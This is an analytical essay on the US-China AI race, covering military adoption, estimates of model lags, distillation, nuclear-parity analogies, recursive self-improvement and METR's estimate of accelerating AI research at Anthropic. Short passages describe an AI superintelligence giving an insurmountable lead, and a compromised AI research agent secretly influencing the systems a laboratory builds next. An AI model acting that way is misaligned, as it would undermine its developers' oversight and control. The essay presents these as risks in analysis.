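| Frontier models | Test scores of released models | Models that developers keep secret |
| Computing power | Chips sold, data centres, electricity use | Smuggled chips, and what the chips are used for |
| Military use | Contracts, budgets, official statements | Whether troops rely on the tools, and whether they work in war |
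| Fielded weapons | Numbers and types of drones and missiles | The quality of the software inside them |

### Ahead in the laboratory, behind in the field

Suppose country A trains a new model in January 2027 and country B matches it in July. A's armed forces then need 30 months to test the model, certify it and install it across their units, while B's need 12. B's troops have it in July 2028 and A's troops get it a year later. The sum is simple:

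lead in military use = lead in models − extra time the leader needs to field them

For country A this gives 6 − 18 = −12 months. Even if A doubled its lead in models to a year, its troops would get each generation of AI six months after B's. The example assumes that both armies get equal value from the same model. If B rushed a system into service and it failed in combat, having it earlier would be worth little.

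The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in AI models is close to meaningless for a military, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works at the security company Binary Defense, told the publication that once models are "good enough", speed of deployment matters more than quality. He thinks the Pentagon's main obstacle is "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use".

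Several American examples fit his account. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, and in July 2025 it received a $200 million Pentagon contract. Talks later broke down because the company refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into a weapon or a sensor, and troops can't use them without a connection. In March 2026 the Army announced ARIA, a project to develop AI that works when communications fail, but it is at an early stage.

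The evidence that China does better is thinner. The same article holds that Beijing can put its technology companies to work for its military much faster than Washington can, citing autonomous drone programmes and the direction of civilian AI firms into military modernisation. One of its examples, from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, is that the AI company DeepSeek is helping to modernise Chinese military health care, which is weak evidence of an advantage in combat. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec notes that the United States already uses AI in operations for intelligence and planning, largely on platforms from companies such as Palantir. He sees the American weakness at the tactical level, where Ukraine has shown how to use AI in autonomous drones. So the United States may lead in one part of military use and trail in another.

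Civilian figures also show that a country can lead in inventing AI without leading in its use. American companies make many of the best models, but the Stanford AI Index of April 2026 ranked the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in Singapore and 54 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. Adoption should not be treated as the true measure of power, however, since wider use of chatbots would not enable the Emirates to defeat the United States in a war.

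### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers measure a lag in months by picking a test score and finding when each country's best model first reached it. If an American model first scored 60 in January and a Chinese model first did so in July, the lag at that score was six months. By July the best American model might score 75, but nobody would know yet how long a Chinese model would take to match it. A measured lag therefore describes only levels that both sides have already reached.

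The published figures for 2026 are fairly close together, although they compare different things.

The Cipher Brief cites some assessments that open Chinese models trail the best closed American ones by three to six months. A model is *open* when its developer publishes the *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the lag nearer to seven months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a range of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks.

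Comparing open models with closed ones is an imperfect way to compare two countries. If a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, a test of open Chinese models will overstate the American lead. A cyber test is closer to military use than a general exam, but a model that is good at breaking into networks may not help steer a drone.

American intelligence agencies can draw on secret information, but the main judgement in their threat assessment of 18 March ranked China as the most capable competitor without measuring the gap between China and the United States. The agencies also said that AI had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts. That is about military use, but it doesn't show which of the two countries uses AI better.

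Perez points out that China runs models that are not publicly available, so the gap between American and Chinese models "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". American developers also have unreleased models. Suppose America's public models are six months ahead of China's. If China's best secret model is four months ahead of its public ones, and America's is only one month ahead, the true gap is three months. If those two numbers are swapped, the true gap is nine months. Someone testing only released models would find a six-month gap in both cases.

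Even an accurate estimate of a lead in months doesn't measure the gap in ability, which also depends on how fast ability is growing. If the leader's ability on some task doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every four months, the same lead makes the leader about 2.8 times as capable. The gap in ability can therefore grow while the lag in months stays the same, much as the American lead in warheads grew in number during the 1950s while shrinking as a ratio.

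### Copying and distillation

The lag may stay short partly because a follower can learn from the leader's products. The usual method is *distillation*, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer does not need the stronger model's weights, and may need only a set of customer accounts. The follower saves money because the leader has already paid to find out how to produce good answers.

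Anyone who stole a model's weights would immediately have the whole model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A spy can also steal the design of a bomb, as Soviet spies did in the 1940s, but a state still has to produce several kilograms of plutonium, or a larger amount of enriched uranium, for every warhead. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on a *Foreign Affairs* critique of the nuclear analogy, contrasts AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt, with the materials for a bomb, which inspectors can track.

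Copying shortens a lead, but a country that relied on distillation alone would always be somewhat behind, because it can't distil a model until it has access to it and then needs time to train its own. It would also need chips to run what it had copied. The leader could protect its position by keeping its best model secret, but its companies would lose the income from selling it, and other governments would know even less about how far ahead it was.

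Outsiders can't easily tell how much Chinese developers owe to distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers may score the same as one developed independently. A bipartisan American bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create a legal framework for dealing with Chinese distillation. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies has called for action on it.

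The same techniques would complicate any agreed limit. If a treaty banned training runs above a certain size, a state could comply and still acquire a model as capable as those the banned runs would produce, by distilling or stealing one that somebody else had trained. Inspectors who correctly reported finding no large training run might therefore misjudge what the state could do.

### AI and the conditions for parity

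The Cold War rivals could live with rough parity partly because they could count each other's weapons, extra weapons eventually added little, enough of their forces would survive an attack to retaliate, and the technology changed slowly. AI capabilities are harder to count, less clearly subject to diminishing returns, and faster to change. The condition about surviving an attack is hard to apply to them.

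The *Foreign Affairs* article argues, in the Russian version published by Minval.az, that governments can track nuclear materials far better than they can track AI components. It adds that states built nuclear weapons and still strictly control them, whereas private companies build most AI, for commercial reasons, and move faster than governments can regulate. This matters for parity because Nixon and Brezhnev could each make commitments about an arsenal that his own government owned. An American president who signed an AI agreement would be making promises about the products of several companies, some of which might be in litigation with the administration.

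Gibbons asks who is in charge. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, while the heads of a few companies decide when to release a model that millions of people may then use, some of them maliciously. She worries about power being concentrated in single individuals, and she thinks the nuclear comparison helps draw attention to it. But she also quotes the *Foreign Affairs* article's claim that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a capability. Release affects measurement because it lets outsiders test the model, which they could not do with a Soviet warhead, and also lets rivals distil it.

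It is also unclear what a treaty would count. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the nuclear analogy because AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model may help plan both an air campaign and a company's deliveries. Counting every capable model would limit both sides' entire economies, but if a treaty counted only military models, either side could quickly put a civilian one to military use.

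A new capability may also be hard to detect when it arrives. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* discusses whether artificial superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, would be a turning point like the atomic test of July 1945. If it were, other countries might not notice. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test within days from radioactive debris in the air, but a company could train a far better model without any outward sign.

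Nuclear weapons were harder to count than this comparison can suggest. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, American officers drew up plans to invade Cuba during the missile crisis without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were on the island. Satellites could count silos in Kazakhstan but were much less help with small warheads in Cuban storage sites, and a mistake about those warheads could have started a nuclear war. A count of the largest weapons can miss the ones that matter in a particular crisis, and this would be a danger with AI too.

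Nobody can yet draw up a table like McNamara's for AI, showing the point beyond which further improvement adds little, and that point probably depends on the task. If a drone already hits its target 95 times in 100, better software can add at most five hits. But when a defensive system goes from stopping 95 of every 100 incoming missiles to stopping 99, the number that get through falls from five to one, so a four-point improvement that would be small for the attacker is very large for the defender.

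Estes's idea of a "good enough" model assumes that many military tasks, like the drone's, have a ceiling above which better AI helps little, so a state slightly behind would not suffer much. Thiessen's argument that better AI helps to build the next AI assumes that at least one task, AI research, has no such ceiling within reach. A government that believed Estes could tolerate a modest American or Chinese lead in models, but one that believed Thiessen could not, even if the lead made no difference to any weapon now in service.

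Survival is an awkward test because AI is not a retaliatory force. A state can store copies of its models in many places, and an attack is unlikely to destroy them all. But running them at scale takes data centres, which are as large and fixed as missile silos and much less well protected. A surviving model also does not let a state retaliate in the way a surviving submarine does. Nuclear weapons are still the main deterrent to an attack on the United States or China.

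The comparison is weakest on the fourth condition, slow change. The first SALT agreements took about 30 months to negotiate. If Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, they would reach the American starting point in the first six months of such a negotiation and keep improving for another two years. Any figures the delegations presented at the first meeting would be useless by the end of the talks.

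In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth explains why speed might undermine deterrence as well as diplomacy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other. Players who meet repeatedly can settle into cooperation, and Kluth thinks something like this happened in the Cold War. He doubts it can happen with AI, which has advanced by leaps within a few months. He prefers an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol, where the main danger is an accident or a miscalculation. Cooperation in a repeated game does require some stability, because a player can reward or punish the other's last move only if it can see that move and the next round will be much like the last. Secrecy about models makes moves harder to see, and rapid progress changes the game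 between rounds. But the United States and China would keep meeting however fast AI moved, so these problems are a reason to expect less cooperation rather than none at all.

Moratto (2026) rejects negotiated parity more directly in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, which also appeared as Watts Up With That?'s *Infinite Friction* (2026). He argues that a static balance of power, negotiated as it was for nuclear weapons, will not bring stability in an age of powerful AI, and he looks instead to control "of the continuum". His objection works well against a fixed ceiling on models, which would be out of date almost at once. But nuclear parity was never quite static, and it survived better missiles because each side could still retaliate. For AI, nobody has identified a capability that would preserve parity in the same way.

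### Chips as the unit

Hardware is the best candidate for counting. Few factories can make advanced chips, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them, housed in buildings with a large supply of electricity. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, 100,000 of them need 100 megawatts before cooling, and a site like that is difficult to hide from satellites. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a system modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only states with sufficiently developed domestic regulation could own powerful chips. The *Foreign Affairs* article is sceptical of such borrowing, but the proposal starts from a quantity that inspectors could check.

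An AI agreement could count chips and leave out model quality, much as the 1972 SALT agreement counted missile launchers and left out missile accuracy.

Existing export controls show some of the difficulty of controlling chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, yet a House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had built its models partly with restricted American chips. A few thousand chips are easy to move and need no more power than a large office building or a small factory. That may be too few to train a frontier model, but enough to run many copies of one that someone else has trained.

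A chip limit would also have a loophole like the one that multiple warheads opened in the 1972 Interim Agreement. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. If they doubled the effective computing power of each chip every year, a five-year freeze on the number of chips, the same length as the Interim Agreement's term, would still allow a 32-fold increase in total effective computing power.

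## Whether a rival could fall too far behind to catch up

Most estimates put Chinese models only a few months behind American ones, but Chris Brose of Anduril thinks that gap could become permanent. In the interview that Thiessen drew on for his contrast with missiles, Brose said the technology could improve so fast that, for anyone who has fallen behind, "it's impossible for you to ever catch up". In his account, the leader's AI would keep improving in ways that the follower's older generation could not match.

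Like Brose, the Washington Examiner's *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* warns that "falling behind may mean never catching up." It compares the competition to a relay in which every stage uses faster technology, so each American delay puts China further ahead.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the process is now called recursive self-improvement. Some people reserve that term for an AI that designs its successor without human help, but Brose's argument also works if people still direct the research.

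In the most extreme version of this argument, a rival would have almost no time to catch up. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a common belief in Silicon Valley that an AI past a certain threshold might become a superintelligence within weeks or hours, and that whoever controlled it would then have an insurmountable scientific lead. The writer, who studies China's technology, is sceptical.

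Brose's conclusion depends on four conditions. AI must speed up AI research. The speed-up must compound, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. The follower must be unable to copy the results quickly. And the leader must not be held back by anything else research requires, such as chips, electricity or time for experiments.

### Why acceleration matters more than speed

An invented example shows how much depends on compounding. Two countries improve their AI along the same path, with the follower always four months behind. Capability initially takes four months to double. The example measures it with a single number, although real AI ability can't be reduced to one.

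If a follower stays four months behind and capability doubles every four months, the leader remains twice as capable however long the race goes on. If capability doubled every two months instead, the same lag would equal two doublings. The leader would then be four times as capable, but it would still be only four times as capable ten years later.

Now suppose that better AI speeds up research, so each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before: 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24. Or suppose that research gets harder, so each doubling takes 10 per cent longer. The table shows the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's.

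| Doublings the leader has completed | Each takes 4 months | Each takes 10% less time than the last | Each takes 10% more time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | about 5 | about 1.3 |
| 20 | 2 | about 52 | about 1.1 |

The follower is four months behind in every cell of this table. But in the accelerating case, the twentieth doubling takes only about half a month, so the leader's four-month head start amounts to between five and six doublings. Brose's premise therefore depends on AI progress accelerating, because if progress were fast but steady, the follower would stay the same number of doublings behind.

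The one exception is if the two countries are not on the same path, perhaps because one has fewer chips. If the leader's capability doubled every four months and the follower's every five, the ratio between them would grow eightfold over five years, even without acceleration. But this is an ordinary shortage, and Thiessen's remedy for a missile gap would work here too. The follower could stop losing ground by getting more chips, provided it could buy or make them.

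Even in the accelerating case, the follower would not necessarily stay behind forever. The first twenty doublings take about 35 months and make the leader roughly a million times as capable as when it started. Each doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 40 months. That is impossible in practice, so progress has to slow down at some point. The follower would then reach the same level about four months later, unless the leader had used its temporary advantage to stop it. A lead that is "never recoverable", as Brose put it, probably requires both the acceleration and some way of using the resulting advantage against the rival.

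### How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI already does a large share of the work at the leading companies. Anthropic claimed that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce those two figures. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that several companies report similar shares of AI-written code. They also found that no system the companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, and that it was unclear how much this automation was speeding up progress.

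A few weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a better answer, at least for one company. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, studying internal data on training runs, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

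METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the processing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

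The "twice as fast" estimate is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on other work may be slower. Anthropic's earlier rate of improvement may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look better. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR also thought it might be underestimating the change, partly because gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

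Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to welcome a finding that its product was improving quickly. But METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower than METR's. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report that was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and higher values considered plausible. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

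Steady growth at individual companies can look like acceleration when their figures are combined. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or four-fold a year and Anthropic about ten-fold. At those rates, the total would grow faster each year as Anthropic became a larger part of it. METR avoided this problem by following a single company, but its main result therefore describes one American developer, while Brose's claim is about countries.

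### Whether the speed-up compounds

In the invented example, if the pace of research doubled once and then held steady, the leader's advantage would rise from two times to four and stay there. The gap would keep growing only if AI kept making research faster and faster.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when that would happen. They model AI progress as a set of feedback loops. In one loop, for example, better AI might speed up research, which then improves AI further. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its overall strength.

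In an invented loop with a strength of 0.5, a 10 per cent improvement in AI helps researchers find another 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, until the total reaches about 20 per cent. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, but it doesn't get any faster after that. With a strength of 1.1, the first 10 per cent would lead to another 11, then 12.1, with each gain larger than the last. So even if METR's finding is exactly right, the loop could still be too weak to make progress keep accelerating.

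In September, Cunningham and his colleagues made a rough estimate of the real feedback loops and found them not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though apparently getting stronger. They also separate narrow from broad ability, because AI could get much better at tests of AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. The difference matters to an army because a country might have an enormous lead in automated AI research and a much smaller one in planning an air campaign.

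*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveyed published experiments and found systems that could retain useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at making further changes. Nobody had shown that this self-improvement reliably accelerates.

One obstacle may be AI's poor research judgement. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which researchers gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished conference papers, but not the findings. The agents had six days, a $3,000 budget and access to powerful chips. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results unaided. The human authors graded the work as conference reviewers would and rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had been poor at choosing which hypothesis to pursue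 and at recognising dead ends. Two papers are a small sample, and the agents mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the models METR examined at Anthropic. But even at Anthropic, staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Others read the same evidence as a warning. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also quotes Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. A curve that began near zero in February is a weak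 basis for predicting the end of 2027. Still, the forecasters who were surprised this year mostly expected too little, which is a reason not to rely heavily on September's finding that the loops were too weak.

### What could keep the follower within reach

Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. If AI research does too, the last column of the table applies, and a four-month lag matters less each year. For this reason, METR said before its study that a large acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising. The study found no strong diminishing returns, and no shortage of ideas, chips or data that seemed likely to stop progress over the next twelve months. METR's staff were not confident in this, since their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. So although diminishing returns are a good reason to doubt that a lead would grow forever, they are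 a weak reason to expect a slowdown by next year.

Physical limits could slow the leader sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and pointed out that faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. If the employees are right about half of the work, and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish, the whole process would go only about 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would make it only twice as fast.

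Adding workers doesn't necessarily remove the wait. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball expects each leading laboratory's effective workforce to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands as AI agents join it. Those agents need chips to run on, and so do the experiments they design. Some experiments also must run in sequence, because researchers need the result of one to plan the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI report in which Phil Trammell argues that such limits on working in parallel could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has fully automated research.

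A bottleneck helps the follower only if it slows the leader at least as much. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls computing power "the single most important input to winning" in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. If he is right, automated research makes an advantage in chips more valuable, because chips then run the automated researchers as well as the experiments. American export controls would widen the gap. If electricity ran short first, the advantage might go to China, which, according to The Cipher Brief, builds more new generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

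Copying is probably the follower's best hope. The Cipher Brief's opinion essay, published in April, says the American lead, once assumed to be more than a year, is two or three months despite the export controls. Most other estimates are a little higher, but none of them shows the follower falling too far behind to catch up. A supporter of Brose could reply that this record is out of date. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025 and measured it partly on models that Anthropic had not released, so a comparison of public models could miss much of it.

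In the accelerating example, copying narrows the gap a great deal but doesn't close it. If distillation or theft cut the follower's lag from four months to two, the leader would be about 10 times as capable as the follower after twenty doublings, rather than 52 times. To hold the ratio steady, the follower would have to copy faster and faster as the doubling time shrank. Unlike a stolen missile, a stolen model could immediately help the thief do research.

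Companies therefore have to protect their methods as well as their models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He evidently thinks that others could copy the methods. Automation may also make theft easier. Sarma and colleagues note that AI research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. A spy who compromised an agent could steal these or secretly influence the systems the laboratory builds next.

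The follower might also get ahead by finding something new. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, argues in AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that automation makes experiments cheaper, which encourages researchers to try unfamiliar designs. He expects faster progress with more surprises, including methods that need far less computing power. Both countries would then find it harder to predict whether a lead will be permanent. But the surprises won't necessarily favour the country that is behind, since the leader can run more experiments.

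The leader could also choose to pause. In the steady example, a one-month pause reduces its advantage from 2 times to about 1.7. In the accelerating example, the same pause reduces its advantage at the twentieth doubling from about 52 times to 24. A pause two years earlier has the same effect as one just beforehand, because the follower stays a month closer from then on. This is the best argument for Thiessen's opposition to a slowdown, but it holds only if the follower continues at full speed while the leader waits.

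So far, calls for restraint have not stopped the research. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, whose study was under way at the time, found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A rival that judged the leader's pace by its public releases could easily think the leader had paused when it had not.

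## Whether the side with better AI would win a war

The second premise of the strong claim is that if Brose is right and one country gains an AI lead its rival cannot close, that country would win a war between them in which neither side uses nuclear weapons. The usual example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China would win if it landed enough troops to take the island, and lose if Taiwan and the United States stopped it.

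A war over Taiwan could be short. David Ochmanek, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon official, thinks American and allied forces might have as little as a week to ten days to defeat an invasion, according to TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*. Both sides would therefore fight with the AI they had already installed. If a company released a far better model on the third day, most troops could do little with it before the invasion succeeded or failed.

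### What AI did in Iran and Ukraine

The United States first used generative AI on a large scale in combat in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It used Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform. Maven drew on satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and more than 150 other feeds, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons, based on stocks and past results against similar targets, and assessed whether a strike would be legal, but people still decided whether to fire.

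*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. AI helped most clearly by saving analysts' time. About 20 people did in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks, according to *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, Money.bg's Bulgarian summary of American newspaper investigations.

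Although the saving in analysts was a hundredfold, the number of strikes only roughly doubled. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said the attack was twice the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, which the United States planned without Maven. Better aircraft and munitions probably explain part of the increase. At the first day's rate, the attackers would have hit 30,000 targets in a month, but they didn't sustain that pace. An air campaign also needs aircraft, crews, munitions and targets worth hitting, and Maven could help only with the targets.

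The attacking aircraft also had to survive Iran's air defences. PerspectivesMed's *Confrontation sino-américane* quotes Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, who thinks the 2026 campaigns in Iran and Venezuela showed American superiority over countries with Chinese and Russian air defences. If Iran had shot down many of the aircraft, the same target list would have led to far fewer strikes.

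Speed also made correct data more important. A missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk, and people familiar with the findings blamed outdated coordinates. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. Those reports did not establish whether Maven had proposed the target, but a faster system using the same outdated data would only have made the same mistake sooner.

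Almost nine months after the first strikes, the United States had not won. Iran, now led by the son of the supreme leader killed on the first day, was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war is good evidence that a large lead in military AI does not guarantee victory, even over a much weaker country. It is weaker evidence about Taiwan, because Iran's government could refuse to give in however many targets were destroyed, whereas an invasion of Taiwan would end if enough ships were destroyed in the Taiwan Strait.

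The war in Ukraine is a better guide to a war in which neither side controls the air. It has also depended heavily on quantity. Both armies started with relatively few drones, and by 2024 the Ukrainian government put its own production at about two million a year. A 2025 essay in The Republic of Agora calls the growth "a change in quantity that became a change in quality."

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that most of these drones still have a human pilot. The pilot loses control if the enemy jams the radio link, which often happens close to the target. Software that recognises the target can steer the drone over the last stretch without a link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

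The gain from AI guidance is worth as much as building five times as many drones, so better AI can replace a great deal of factory output. But the guidance software is small enough to run on a cheap chip in the drone, and making it doesn't require a frontier model. Russia has fielded drones with similar guidance. After four years of fighting, neither Russia nor Ukraine had won.

### From a better model to a fighting force

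A better AI model improves an army only if the country gives the model access to military data, connects it to sensors and command systems, builds enough weapons, trains its units and changes its tactics. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to speed up all these steps in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 that set out the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "speed wins" and ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force.

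*Data* comes first, because a model can't find a ship in radar recordings it can't access. The Pentagon had told its services in May 2021 to catalogue their data. Hegseth now gave them 30 days to hand over the catalogues, and required any official who refused a request for data to justify the refusal within a week. He had to repeat the order after more than four years, which suggests that access to data had been a serious obstacle. Data can also mislead, since an invasion fleet could include decoys and software trained on peacetime images might pick the wrong ships.

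Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He called this "AI Model Parity", meaning parity with what the public can buy, not with China. According to the opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, the American military can take over a year to certify a vendor and its model. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a framework for Pentagon programme managers, points out that Congress imposed binding requirements at about the same time. Hegseth can waive the Pentagon's rules, but he can't waive these requirements because they are law.

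Integration has taken much longer than 30 days. The programme behind Maven began in 2017, nine years before the Iran war. In a war over Taiwan, China would attack the satellites and radio links that connect a model to its users, so a system that worked in the Iran war might fail there.

Building weapons in quantity is slower still. American industry is set up to build about 150 combat aircraft a year, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. If the Air Force lost several hundred in a war with China, it would probably wait well over two or three years for replacements. Taiwan's government has proposed a special budget of about $40 billion for 2026 to 2033, which would buy, among other things, more than 200,000 aerial drones and 1,000 unmanned boats, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*.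 It wants factories on the island to make 100,000 drones a month by 2030 and export about half of them. Lieutenant General Huang Wen-chi, the defence ministry's head of strategic planning, admits that Taiwan started relatively late, as La Nación's *Un “infierno de drones”, la táctica de defensa* reports.

People also have to learn to fight differently. In Ukraine, a gun crew that stays put after firing may be killed before it can fire again. Shu Hsiao-huang, of a Taiwanese military research institute, says in Portal Obronny's *Tajwan przygotowuje się na inwazję* that the army's front-line operations must change completely, and that this is very hard for soldiers who have not been to war. Staff officers need training too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that human control could be reduced to reflexively clicking "accept, accept, accept".

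If one step fails, improving the others may achieve nothing. Suppose AI finds 400 landing craft in the strait, but the defenders have only 100 missiles ready to fire. A model that found 800 would not help them sink more ships unless it also chose better targets, but another 100 missiles might sink dozens more.

Hegseth's plan is mainly about software and organisation. He set up seven projects, each with a single leader, and wanted first demonstrations within six months. Swarm Forge tests ways of fighting with and against AI, while Agent Network develops AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil gives frontier models to the department's three million staff. Hegseth accepted that moving fast would cause failures, but wrote that moving too slowly was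 riskier than "imperfect alignment", or AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. An article in The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not match the plan.

### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese strategists describe a progression from mechanised war, fought with engines, to "informationized" war, fought with networks and sensors, and then to "intelligentized" war, in which AI takes over part of the thinking. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

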